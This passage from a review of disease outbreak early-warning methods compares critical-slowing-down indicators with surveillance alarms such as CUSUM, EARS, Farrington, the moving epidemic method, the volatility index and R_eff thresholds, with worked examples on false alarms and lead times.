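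The number of links did much better: with daily flight data, it explained 92 per cent of the variation in cases 19 days later. But Fragua and colleagues chose that shift because it gave the best fit of all those from 0 to 30 days, and they also adjusted the threshold for a link. Europe had essentially one wave in that period, and two curves that each rise and fall once will often match well after a suitable shift. Someone using the method in early March 2020 would not have known that the best shift was 19 days. The study also has no alarm rule for the link count, and therefore no false-alarm rate.

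### How model-free are these markers?

The methods are only partly free of training, although nearly all these studies call the markers model-free and mostly mean by this that no training is needed. Yang and colleagues trained their alarm rule on data from other years, which raised the AUC from 0.739 with a fixed twofold limit to 0.899. The other versions use twofold, threefold, fivefold or eightfold limits, and any such limit is a fitted parameter if it was chosen from past outbreaks.

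The choice of what to measure comes from bifurcation theory. Li and colleagues describe the marker as an elaboration of critical slowing down and, in the same paper, as model-free. The markers assume nothing specific about how a disease spreads, apart from which districts are connected. They are therefore less closely tied to theory than the indicators derived from SIS and SIR models, and they lack those models' predictions about when a signal should fail or reverse.

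That matters because the best statistic may depend on the transition. In *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics*, MacLaren, Aihara and Masuda (2024) tested six simpler signals that need only one measurement from each place. They simulated four kinds of system, including an SIS epidemic, on 35 networks. No signal was best throughout, although the coefficient of variation and the skewness across places tended to do well. A similar test of the composite score could use simulated epidemics, some that cross the threshold on a known date and some that never reach it. This would show whether the score detects an approaching threshold or only the growth after it.

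## Surveillance alarms based on case counts and their growth

Most alarms that health agencies run compare the latest case count with an expected count. The expected count may come from the past week, from the same season in earlier years, or from the quiet weeks before past influenza epidemics.

### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative-sum chart keeps a running total of how far counts have exceeded expectations. *Outbreak detection and evaluation of a school-based influenza-like-illness syndromic surveillance*, a study of schools in Tianjin, China, uses this formula:

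S_t = max{0, S_(t−1) + [x_t − (μ + kσ)]/σ}

Here x_t is the latest count, μ the expected count and σ its standard deviation. The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from adding to the total S. The alarm sounds when S exceeds 2.

Suppose a district expects 10 cases a week with a standard deviation of 3, and k is 1. Only counts above 13 then raise the total:

| Week | Cases | Added to the total | S |
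|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | −1.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 12 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 16 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 17 | 1.33 | 3.00 (alarm) |

No single week's count is unusual on its own. A rule that checked each week separately and required a count more than three standard deviations above the mean would need more than 19 cases to raise an alarm. But this chart gives more false alarms than the single-week rule. If weekly counts are independent and normally distributed, and their distribution stays the same, the chart gives a false alarm about once in five years, compared with once in 14 years for the single-week rule. An agency with 100 such charts would see about 20 false alarms a year.

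The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed the Early Aberration Reporting System, a version that needs hardly any history because it takes the mean and standard deviation from seven recent days. *Evaluation of Outbreak Detection Performance Using Multi-Stream Syndromic Surveillance for Influenza-Like Illness*, a 2014 study of rural Hubei, describes the system as standard in both the United States and China. It has three settings: C1 uses the seven days just before the current one, C2 skips the two most recent days, and C3 adds up the excesses of the last three days. In Tianjin, staff confirmed an outbreak only after two C3 alarms in a row.

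C1 and C2 don't accumulate anything, although people often call all three methods cumulative sums. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* notes that at the usual setting C1 reduces to the three-standard-deviation rule. The two-day gap in C2 makes it much more sensitive to steady growth. If cases grew perfectly smoothly, C1 would fire only at growth of about 40 per cent a day, because the growth inflates the mean and standard deviation of the past week. C2 would fire at about 3 per cent a day, though random variation makes this harder in practice.

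### The Farrington regression alarm

With several years of records, an agency can allow for season and long-term trend. The Flexible Farrington algorithm does this with a regression on weekly counts, usually from the last five years:

log μ_t = θ + βt + δ_j(t)

μ_t is the expected count in week t, β the long-term trend, and δ a seasonal term that takes one of ten values depending on the time of year. The variance is a multiple of the mean, which allows for more scatter than a Poisson distribution has. Past outbreaks would inflate the expected count, so the algorithm gives unusually high past weeks less weight.

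It then calculates an exceedance score:

X = (observed − expected)/(upper limit − expected)

The system raises an alarm when the score X is 1 or more. If the expected count is 20 and the variance is twice the mean, the upper limit at the usual setting is 39 cases. Ordinary variation should exceed that limit in only 0.5 per cent of weeks. Thirty cases give a score of 0.53 and no alarm, while 45 give 1.32 and an alarm. An agency that checks 1,000 series a week should still expect up to five false alarms a week. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* explains that the system therefore ranks the flagged diseases by score, so that staff can start with the most unusual.

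The UK Health Security Agency runs the Farrington algorithm every week, and many other European public health institutes use it, according to Simms, Charlett and colleagues (2025) in *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system*. The CDC and Japan's National Institute of Infectious Diseases also used a Farrington algorithm to estimate excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, as *Excess deaths from non-COVID-19-related causes in Japan and 47 prefectures* notes.

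The trend term is meant to absorb slow changes, such as better reporting. It also absorbs part of the slow rise in cases as immunity falls, the change that methods based on critical slowing down are meant to detect.

### What happened to it in 2020

Because COVID-19 had no five-year record, the agency rebuilt the algorithm to run daily for 316 English local authorities from July 2020, as Simms and colleagues describe. The new version fitted the regression to counts from 15 to 56 days earlier, with a day-of-the-week term instead of a seasonal one, and compared the last 14 days of counts with the extrapolated trend. An area was flagged red if counts exceeded the upper limit on at least two of those 14 days, or the expected count on at least 12.

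If the extrapolation were perfect, the days were independent and the limit were exceeded by chance on 1 per cent of days, four or five of the 316 areas would be red on any given day even if nothing unusual were happening. The real number was probably higher, because extrapolation errors affect all 14 days at once. In late summer 2020, red areas had priority for extra testing and contact tracing.

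The first version of the alarm adjusted for the number of tests. When secondary schools began regular testing in March 2021, the number of tests rose sharply and then fell. The fall raised the share of positive tests, and more areas turned red without a matching rise in cases. The agency went back to using plain case counts.

Simms and colleagues could not estimate sensitivity, specificity or timeliness, because nobody knew when incidence had truly risen in each area. Simulations avoid this problem. Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, tested 21 algorithms on simulated weekly counts and found false-positive rates from 0.7 to 59.9 per cent. For *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* (Mathes, Lall and colleagues, 2017), New York City's health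 department added artificial outbreaks to its own emergency-department data. With specificity fixed at 95 per cent, the best of six methods that used only case timing found 19 per cent of these outbreaks. At that specificity, a method run daily raises a false alarm about once every 20 days.

### The moving epidemic method for influenza

Seasonal influenza returns every winter, so surveillance aims to detect when the season has started. The moving epidemic method marks the start by a level of activity known in the influenza literature as the "epidemic threshold".

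Vega, Lozano and colleagues (2015), in *Influenza surveillance in Europe*, describe a three-step method for setting alarm thresholds from past seasons. It first splits each season into the weeks before, during and after the epidemic by finding the run of weeks that contains the largest share of the season's cases and lengthening it until another week would add too little. Next, it pools the highest weekly values from before each epidemic, about 30 in all, and sets the threshold for the start of an epidemic near the top of their range. Finally, it uses the highest weekly values during past epidemics to set thresholds for medium, high and very high intensity.

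*Establishing influenza epidemic thresholds and intensity levels in Türkiye* (Ontas, 2026) applied the method to ten seasons of data on the percentage of patient samples that tested positive for influenza. With ten seasons, the method takes three pre-epidemic weeks from each and sets the start level at the mean of these 30 values plus 1.645 standard deviations. For example, if the mean were 6 per cent and the standard deviation 2.5, the start level would be 10.1 per cent. The actual start level for Türkiye was 10.59 per cent.

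When Ontas tested each season against levels calculated from the others, sensitivity was 0.77 and specificity 0.88. These figures are for individual weeks, and the same method was used afterwards to classify which weeks were epidemic. They therefore measure how well the method's real-time classifications match its retrospective ones.

Türkiye's average season crosses the start level in week 49 and peaks about four weeks later, in week 1. Dynamic network markers gave the same average lead to the influenza peak in Tokyo. The countries and data differ, so the two results can't be compared directly, but they suggest that a warning before the peak is weak evidence of a method's merit.

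The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control and the World Health Organization's European office have adopted the method, and more than 28 European countries have applied it. The UK Health Security Agency still used it to grade activity in its *National flu and COVID-19 surveillance report* (2026) of 30 July. Studies differ on how many weeks above the level mark the start of a season. *Transmissibility of influenza during the 21st-century epidemics, Spain* uses the first week above it, while the Scottish study *Moving epidemic method (MEM) applied to virology data* requires at least two consecutive weeks.

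The level that marks the start of an epidemic in one country cannot be used for another. Vega and colleagues found start levels below 10 consultations per 100,000 people in Sweden and Estonia, and above 100 in Belgium and Poland. They also required data from at least five past seasons and left out the 2009 pandemic, so the method cannot be used for a new disease.

*Early Detection of Influenza outbreaks in the United States* (2019) searched 240 candidate data series for the best early alarm and chose eight measures of Google searches and Wikipedia page views. An alarm on a fixed week of the year came only a few weeks later than the optimized one in seasonal influenza, but failed to give early warning in the 2009 pandemic scenario.

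### The epidemic volatility index

The epidemic volatility index needs no previous seasons. Kostoulas, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *The epidemic volatility index, a novel early warning tool*, borrowed the idea from stock-market indices that track how much prices fluctuate. They calculate the standard deviation, s, of new cases in a moving window, and then its relative change from one day to the next:

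EVI = (s_t − s_(t−1))/s_t

The method issues a warning only when this change exceeds a limit and the latest count is above the previous week's average. Each day, it tries every combination of limit and window length up to 30 days, and picks the pair that would so far have best predicted whether average cases over the next week would be at least 20 per cent higher than over the past week.

Kostoulas and colleagues tested it on COVID-19 cases from January 2020 to April 2021, smoothed with a seven-day average:

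| Place | Rise to predict | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 20% | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Italy | 50% | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| New York State | 20% | 0.55 | 0.88 |

The index's sensitivity of 0.82 is calculated over days rather than waves, so a warning in the middle of a wave counts as a success as long as cases keep rising. Kostoulas and colleagues say that runs of consecutive warnings marked the start of waves everywhere, that false warnings occurred singly, and that missed days clustered near the peaks. Waiting for a run of warnings would therefore remove many false ones but delay the alarm.

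The article cites O'Regan and Drake's work on rising variance in support of its index, but the index mostly measures growth. If cases grow by a constant percentage, their standard deviation grows by the same percentage. At 20 per cent a week, the index is 0.026 whatever the window, almost exactly the daily growth rate. An obvious alternative is to predict a rise next week whenever cases rose by 20 per cent this week. The article doesn't compare the index with that rule, so it is unclear what measuring volatility adds.

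Pateras, Meletis and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in *The convergence epidemic volatility index (cEVI) as an alternative early warning tool* that the original index was sometimes slow in the first wave and in sudden later ones. The cEVI splits the window in half and tests whether average cases are higher in the later half, which makes it explicitly a growth alarm. It warned more consistently during waves than the original but gave more false warnings around the peaks.

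They also compared the indices with the original Farrington algorithm in France, India, South Africa and the United States. Accuracy was most often highest when a warning required both indices to agree. This combination and the Farrington algorithm had the highest shares of correct warnings, although Farrington was designed for diseases with years of historical data.

### Alarms when R_eff passes 1

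A more direct approach is to estimate R_eff and raise an alarm when it exceeds 1. A common estimate divides new infections by the earlier infections that could have caused them:

R_t = I_t/(w₁I_(t−1) + w₂I_(t−2) + …)

I_t is the number of new infections in week t, and the weights w are the shares of transmission that occur in each week after a person is infected. If half of transmission occurs after one week and half after two, and the last three weeks had 36, 44 and 48 new infections, R_eff is 48/(0.5 × 44 + 0.5 × 36) = 1.2.

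An estimate of R_eff above 1 may be due to chance, so a sensible alarm requires a high probability that R_eff really is above 1. If 40 infections are expected at an R_eff of 1 and 48 occur, that probability is 91 per cent, assuming Poisson counts and a flat prior on R_eff. It is 76 per cent for six infections when five are expected, and more than 99.9 per cent for 480 when 400 are expected. The estimate is 1.2 in all three cases, but an alarm that requires 95 per cent goes off only in the largest outbreak. Superspreading makes counts more variable, which delays the alarm further.

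The weights depend on the time between successive infections, which researchers usually infer from the serial interval, the time between the onset of symptoms in successive cases. A wrong value distorts the size of R_eff more than the date it passes 1. If cases grow by 10 per cent a week, R_eff is about 1.07 when successive infections are five days apart and 1.21 when they are 14 days apart, but both values are above 1 because cases are growing. An alarm based on R_eff is therefore also a growth alarm, with the advantage that its threshold has a meaning, since at R_eff = 1 each infection causes one more on average.

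How a formula handles imported cases matters more when a disease persists only because of them. Suppose a country has 100 measles cases every week, 20 of them infected abroad. Because cases are steady, a formula that doesn't separate imported from local cases gives an R_eff of exactly 1. Taking the imported cases out of the numerator gives 0.8, the true value. An agency that doesn't record where people caught measles could believe for years that the disease was at the threshold of sustained local spread.

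Delays slow these alarms in two ways. A case reported today may reflect an infection ten days ago, so the estimate describes transmission at that time. The latest counts are also incomplete. If 100 cases this week would mean an R_eff of 1 and 120 people fell ill, the correct estimate is 1.2. With only 80 per cent of the reports in, it is 0.96. In England's daily COVID-19 system, about 90 per cent of cases had arrived by the fourth day after the swab. Its graphs left out the two most recent days and marked the last four as uncertain. Statisticians can scale up recent counts to allow for late reports, but this adds uncertainty to the estimate that decisions depend on.

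### Search data across 50 states

People may search for symptoms before they see a doctor, and well before their case appears in official figures. In *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems*, Stolerman, Clemente and colleagues (2023) used digital traces such as these searches to anticipate COVID-19 outbreaks in 97 US counties. They defined an outbreak as starting when R_eff rose above 1 and stayed there for two weeks, so onset in their study nearly coincides with crossing the epidemic threshold.

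An alarm counted as early if it came up to six weeks before onset. This window is generous because onsets were frequent. The 2022 preprint identified 252 across the 50 states, or about five per state in roughly two years, so an alarm on a random date would count as early about 29 per cent of the time.

*A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* describes the system that ran in every state in the 2024–25 season. Leonardo Clemente and Mauricio Santillana, who worked on the county study, helped build it. The system checks Google search trends and surveillance data for anomalies, and several algorithms vote on whether to raise an alarm. Transfer learning lets it apply patterns learned in one setting to another with less data.

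The system detected 98.0 per cent of onsets, with an average lead of about five weeks to the onset and two weeks to the peak. More than 82 per cent of its alarms were correct. If each state had one onset for each of the three illness measures the system tracks, it would have detected 147 of 150 onsets with at most about 32 false alarms. These results, produced while the season was under way, are far better than any that methods based on critical slowing down have achieved on real outbreaks.

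How useful the five-week lead is depends on how onset is defined, which the abstract does not say. If onset is the date when activity passes a set level, infections may have been growing for weeks by then, so a warning five weeks earlier might still come after R_eff passed 1. Defining onset is a difficulty for the whole field. *Ensemble-labeling of infectious disease time series to evaluate early warning systems* addresses the lack of a gold standard by having three methods vote on when each outbreak started.

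The lead time should also be compared with that of a fixed calendar date. The researchers say that the timing of outbreaks was historically uncertain by 10 to 20 weeks, and that their system narrows this to between two and six. If so, a fixed date would do much worse. But the 2019 influenza study found a gap of only a few weeks, so it would be worth testing the system and a fixed date on the same season.

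### Growth before the threshold

Most of these alarms detect growth that has already begun. Methods based on critical slowing down are meant to work earlier, while R_eff is still below 1 and no chain of infection can keep growing.

But counts can also rise in that period. With four imported cases a week and infections that last a week, the average is 20 cases a week at an R_eff of 0.8 and 40 at 0.9. A cumulative-sum chart that kept 20 as its baseline would probably raise an alarm within weeks of the average reaching 40, while R_eff was still below 1. If R_eff rises by 0.1 a year, the alarm would come about a year before R_eff reaches 1. C1 and the volatility index would not detect such a slow rise, because they compare the present with the last few days or weeks.

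Doubled imports would set the chart off just as readily, so someone would still have to trace where people caught the disease.

After a small town crosses the epidemic threshold, years may pass before an imported case starts an outbreak. Until then, count-based alarms have nothing to detect, and with no recent cases the formula for R_eff divides zero by zero.

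## How the two families compare

Theory-based methods mostly warn that the threshold is approaching, while model-free methods mostly detect growth that has already begun. They also differ in the data they need and in what an agency learns from an alarm.

| Method | Event it can warn of | Data needed | Main assumption | Common false alarm | What an agency learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing-down indicators | Approach to the threshold, months or years ahead if R_eff rises slowly | Years of regular counts | R_eff changes slowly and no earlier outbreak is still fading | Chance trends, outbreaks of a similar illness | Transmission may be rising, cause unknown |
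| Likelihood method | Approach to the threshold, with a date | Years of counts, the import rate and the infectious period | R0 rises in a straight line | Chance clusters | Roughly how long is left |
| Classifiers trained on simulations | Approach to the threshold, or early growth | Weeks to years of counts | Real epidemics resemble the simulated ones | Isolated outbreaks | A risk score |
| Permutation entropy | Growth already under way | Months of counts with few ties | Ordinary counts are irregular | Steadily falling cases | Cases follow a trend, up or down |
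| Dynamic network markers | Fast growth, weeks before the peak | Weeks of counts from many districts | A leading group of districts changes first | Unknown, since studies don't report them | Where the change began |
| Surveillance alarms | Unusual counts or growth, mostly after the threshold | One week to five years of counts | Past counts show what is normal | More testing, more imports | Cases are above normal now |

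Slowing-down methods need records from the years when a disease is rare, which is when agencies are most tempted to stop keeping them. Brett and colleagues (2018) give the example of mumps, which the CDC dropped from its weekly report in 2002 after a period of low incidence and restored after a series of large outbreaks, notably in the Midwest in 2006. A surveillance alarm that needs only seven days of counts could have restarted within a week, while a slowing-down indicator would have needed years.

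### A likelihood test for emergence

An analyst can also test directly whether a rising reproduction number explains the counts better than a constant one. Boettiger and Hastings proposed such a test for tipping points in general, using a model of random fluctuations around a steady state. That model allows fractional and negative numbers of infected people, so in 2017 Brett and colleagues replaced it with the birth–death–immigration process.

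For any value of R0, this process gives the exact probability of going from, say, three infected people this week to five next week. Multiplying these probabilities over all weeks gives the likelihood, the probability of the whole series. The method finds the highest likelihood it can reach with a constant R0, and then the highest with

R0(t) = R0(0) + ΔR0 × t

where ΔR0 is the sweep rate. The test statistic, called Cox's δ, is

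δ = 2(ln L_rising − ln L_constant)

δ can't be negative, because a constant R0 is the special case ΔR0 = 0. Brett and colleagues conclude that a disease is emerging if δ exceeds 2, a cutoff based on a standard penalty for the extra parameter. In the simulated example where they predicted the threshold to within about six months, δ was 10.8, so the best rising R0 made the data about 220 times as probable as the best constant one.

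The limit of 2 is lenient. If the fit allows R0 only to stay level or rise, standard large-sample theory implies that a disease with a constant R0 would exceed the limit in about 8 per cent of tests, and an agency would repeat the test many times. Brett and colleagues saw spurious rises in δ when R0 stayed at 0.5, though longer windows made them smaller.

δ and the slowing-down indicators were tested on the same simulations of an SIS disease in 1,000 people, with week-long infections and one imported case a week. R0 rose steadily from 0 to 2 over 10, 20, 30 or 40 years. When the rise took 10 or 20 years and the window covered at least 200 weeks, δ exceeded 2 before R0 reached the epidemic threshold of 1 in more than three quarters of runs.

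When R0 rose more slowly, δ performed worse and the indicators performed better. If R0 hardly changes within a window, a constant R0 fits almost as well as a rising one, so δ stays small. An indicator does better because its window then reflects the current R0. When R0 rises by 0.2 a year, it changes by 0.38 within 100 weeks, and the indicator averages over that whole change. Every indicator except the coefficient of variation responded clearly when R0 took longer than ten years to go from 0 to 2.

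Brett and colleagues call the two approaches complementary, which seems fair. But they did not compare the two at the same false-alarm rate, so it is unclear which would detect more emerging diseases for a given number of false alarms. The model fits also appear to have used the true import and recovery rates, which the indicators don't need.

With those extra inputs, the likelihood method can estimate the date of the threshold. The estimates were close to the true date on average, but their 95 per cent ranges were wide. With long windows, most errors put the threshold too late, which is more dangerous for a health agency than putting it too early.

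### Few tests on the same data

The comparisons above are all between theory-based methods. No study appears to have compared slowing-down indicators with permutation entropy, a volatility index or a working surveillance alarm on the same real outbreaks, though a few come close.

The 2017 simulations also tested Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity. Entropy did about as well as variance. For both, the values that nearly always meant an R0 below 1 were only slightly lower than those that nearly always meant an R0 above 1. Kolmogorov complexity did badly. A value of 0.8 was compatible with every R0 from 0 to 2, whereas a variance of 40 indicated an R0 between about 0.8 and 1.1.

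Delecroix and colleagues conclude in their review that complexity measures, including Shannon and permutation entropy, perform worse than slowing-down indicators. That conclusion is too broad, given how well Shannon entropy did here. One failure they cite is also weak evidence, because it concerned COVID-19's first wave, which did not approach the threshold gradually. But the good result for Shannon entropy doesn't carry over to permutation entropy. Shannon entropy rises here because case counts spread over a wider range, and permutation entropy ignores the size of the counts.

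*Predictability limit of partially observed systems* calculates permutation entropy and autocorrelation on the same data, weekly US reports of eight diseases. When the researchers kept only a fraction of the reported cases, entropy rose and autocorrelation fell, so under-reporting weakens both measures. This implies that if doctors started to report more cases, entropy would fall and autocorrelation would rise with no change in transmission, and an analyst could mistake either change for a warning. The study doesn't test whether either measure can detect an outbreak.

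Gao and colleagues compared 22 general features with five slowing-down indicators, but they trained both sets on simulated epidemics, so neither was model-free in practice. Both needed a fair amount of data. For series that ended 30 points before the threshold, the AUC rose quickly as their length increased from 5 to 100 points, then stayed above 0.97.

The closest thing to a direct comparison on real outbreaks is between Brett and Rohani's risk score and a simple growth detector, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of case counts. The growth detector did as well or better for whooping cough and the risk score did better for one dengue outbreak, which is too little evidence to say which is better overall.

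### Why scores from separate papers can't be ranked

Without direct comparisons, it is tempting to line up the AUC values from different papers. But an AUC depends as much on the comparison series as on the detector. Suppose a detector uses the index of dispersion, and the logarithm of its estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.7. The disease to detect has an R0 of 0.9, so its expected index is 10:

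| R0 of the comparison disease | Expected index of dispersion | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.76 |

The detector is the same in every row. Published results differ in a similar way. With good reporting, the variance had an AUC of about 1 in the 2018 simulations by Brett and colleagues, where the comparison disease had no transmission. They found the same general pattern when they repeated the experiment with a comparison disease that had an R0 of 0.5. In the simulations by Arnold and Ferrari, the variance had an AUC of 0.70, even with a perfect diagnostic test. Their comparison series could have an R_eff as high as 0.9, which probably explains part of the gap.

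Lead times are also hard to rank because studies measure them to different events and usually leave out the outbreaks a method missed. Only ten of the 37 studies in the review by Delecroix and colleagues reported a lead time, and only one reported a false-positive rate. Of the 37, 36 found significant signs of critical slowing down. The reviewers suspect publication bias, which seems likely.

### Late for the threshold, early for the outbreak

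The choice of event to detect can reverse the ranking of two detectors, even on the same data. In a hypothetical case, ten districts all cross the epidemic threshold in week 0. Detector A tracks critical slowing down and gives a warning ten weeks before the crossing, but in only five districts. Detector B flags unusually large clusters and gives a warning 20 weeks after the crossing, in nine districts.

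| Event to warn of | Timely alarms from A | Timely alarms from B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in week 0 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| First large outbreak, if it starts in week 60 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| First large outbreak, if it starts in week 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

B looks useless as a warning of the threshold. It is clearly better than A as a warning of the outbreak if the bifurcation delay is 60 weeks, but useless for that purpose if the delay is ten weeks.

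The delay depends heavily on the number of imported infections. Dibble and colleagues' formula gives a median delay of 2.9 years for a town with two imported infections a year and about six months for a port with 50, assuming constant-rate infection and an R0 that rises by 0.1 a year. An alarm that typically comes a year after the threshold would usually precede the outbreak in the town but follow its onset in the port. Testing the alarm in only one of these places would therefore be misleading about the other.

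Slowing-down alarms can also come after the threshold. In the 2017 simulations, the indicators lagged behind R0. Arnold and Ferrari ended every series at the threshold, so an alarm one month later would have counted as a miss, however long the outbreak took to arrive. In 2020, Southall and colleagues calculated the AUC up to two end points, one before the threshold and one after it. More studies should do this and add a third end point at the onset of the first large outbreak.

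The choice of which event to warn about depends on how long the response takes to prepare. A vaccination campaign that takes a year to organise needs a warning of the threshold, but a hospital that needs three weeks to free up beds can wait for a warning of the outbreak.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose 5 of 100 districts are nearing the threshold, and a detector has 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity. On average, it raises correct alarms in 4 of those 5 districts and false alarms in 9.5 of the other 95, so about 30 per cent of its alarms are correct.

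Better specificity would help far more than better sensitivity. If the detector caught all five districts, 34 per cent of alarms would be right. If its sensitivity stayed at 80 per cent but its specificity rose to 99 per cent, 81 per cent of alarms would be right.

The share of alarms that are right also depends on how common the event is. If 20 of 100 districts were nearing the threshold, 67 per cent of the original detector's alarms would be right, but this would fall to 7 per cent if only one district were. This is one reason why more than 82 per cent of alarms could be correct in the system that watched US states for respiratory outbreaks in 2024–25, since those outbreaks come almost every winter. Current indicators would do much worse for a rare event. If 5 of 100 districts were nearing the threshold, and sensitivity and specificity were both 0.72, in line with the accuracy of Arnold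 and Ferrari's best alarms, about 12 per cent of alarms would be right.

Whether 30 per cent is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. Suppose each alarm leads to a check of vaccination records and a small blood survey, at a hypothetical cost of $10,000 per district. Following up 13.5 alarms would cost $135,000 and find four vulnerable districts, at about $34,000 each. Surveying all 100 districts would find all five, but at $200,000 each. Following the alarms would therefore cost about one-sixth as much per vulnerable district found, but would miss one.

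Now suppose every alarm immediately triggers a $500,000 vaccination campaign. The campaigns cost $6.75 million in total, of which $4.75 million is spent in districts that were not nearing the threshold. Even if every campaign in a district nearing the threshold prevents an outbreak, the policy pays for itself only if an outbreak costs more than about $1.7 million.

Arnold and Ferrari likewise argue that more false alarms are acceptable when a preliminary investigation is a small burden compared with the illness that inaction would allow. Harris and colleagues suggest following a malaria alarm with a search for an underlying change, such as growing drug resistance. Delecroix and colleagues warn that without such checks, a false alarm could lead to unnecessary interventions or even end an elimination programme prematurely.

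Japan's surveillance system has used this kind of calculation. *Evaluation of a Method for Issuing Warnings Pre-epidemics and Epidemics in Japan* describes pre-epidemic warnings for influenza-like illness, chickenpox, rubella, measles and mumps. A warning means the area should reach the level for an epidemic warning within four weeks. This is a modest prediction, but an agency can check it every month. The designers based the alarm level on sensitivity, specificity and the share of warnings that proved right.

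### Is the plain average enough?

Several simulation studies suggest that the average number of cases does as well as any slowing-down statistic. In the Niger simulations by Tredennick and colleagues, it matched the variance and the autocorrelation before re-emergence, and in Arnold and Ferrari's alarms it tied with the variance. In the 2018 simulations, the mean and the variance kept an AUC above 0.85 with weekly data even when reporting was extremely clumped.

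The variance responds more strongly to R0 than the mean does, but it is much harder to measure. In the birth–death–immigration process with week-long infections, four imports a week and an R0 of 0.9, two years of weekly counts give a standard error of roughly 20 per cent of the true value for the mean and 60 per cent for the variance. This larger error cancels out the variance's stronger response.

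But these simulations kept the import rate almost constant. Brett and colleagues (2018) suggest that indicators unaffected by imports may do better when the import rate is uncertain. Mean incidence also did worse than Brett and Rohani's combined score at distinguishing US states where whooping cough returned from those where it didn't.

The claim seems right for one place over time, as long as imported cases and reporting stay steady. Relying on it is risky where travel or testing is changing, and it is wrong for comparisons between places.

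The gap between the two families narrows because a cumulative-sum chart can track the average number of cases without a theory of transmission. Theory becomes useful after the chart raises an alarm, because it helps distinguish a rise in transmission from a rise in imported cases.

### Matching the method to the disease

When immunity to measles is slowly declining, officials can often measure the decline directly through vaccination records and blood surveys, which should come first. Slowing-down indicators can add a check where records are poor, provided the region is large enough that cases are nearly always present. Tredennick and colleagues suggest using such signals to decide where to strengthen surveillance, look for gaps in immunity and vaccinate. The likelihood method is also worth trying, because a fall in immunity of one percentage point a year makes R_eff rise at a speed at which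 δ did well, and measles investigators often know which cases came from abroad.

An ordinary growth alarm, applied to each variant separately, is the better choice when a new variant spreads well from its first case. This works only if laboratories test enough samples to tell the variants apart.

An entirely new pathogen that spills over from animals has no earlier case series to analyse, as Delecroix and colleagues point out. A virus that repeatedly infects people from an animal source and slowly adapts to them fits the birth–death–immigration process very well. Brett and colleagues name H7N9 bird flu and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) as candidates in their 2018 paper. Investigators can often trace which patients caught the virus from animals, which provides the import rate for the likelihood method. However, the process leaves out superspreading, which has occurred with MERS,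 and one large hospital cluster could push δ over its limit without a lasting change in R0.

The 2018 paper rules out Ebola for early-warning signals because estimates of its R0 have consistently been above 1. Each introduction can start a large outbreak, so the priority is to find the first cases quickly. The paper also rules out HIV for methods based on autocorrelation, because the time between one infection and the next is so long.

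O'Dea and colleagues describe seasonal influenza as straightforward to anticipate, since outbreaks come every winter. Critical slowing down has little time to develop. If R_eff rises from 0.8 to 1.2 in ten weeks and infections last five days, case numbers stop keeping pace with R_eff when it reaches about 0.83, less than a week into the rise. It is sensible to rely on the calendar and a start level from past seasons, and to run a growth alarm all year in case a pandemic strain arrives in summer.
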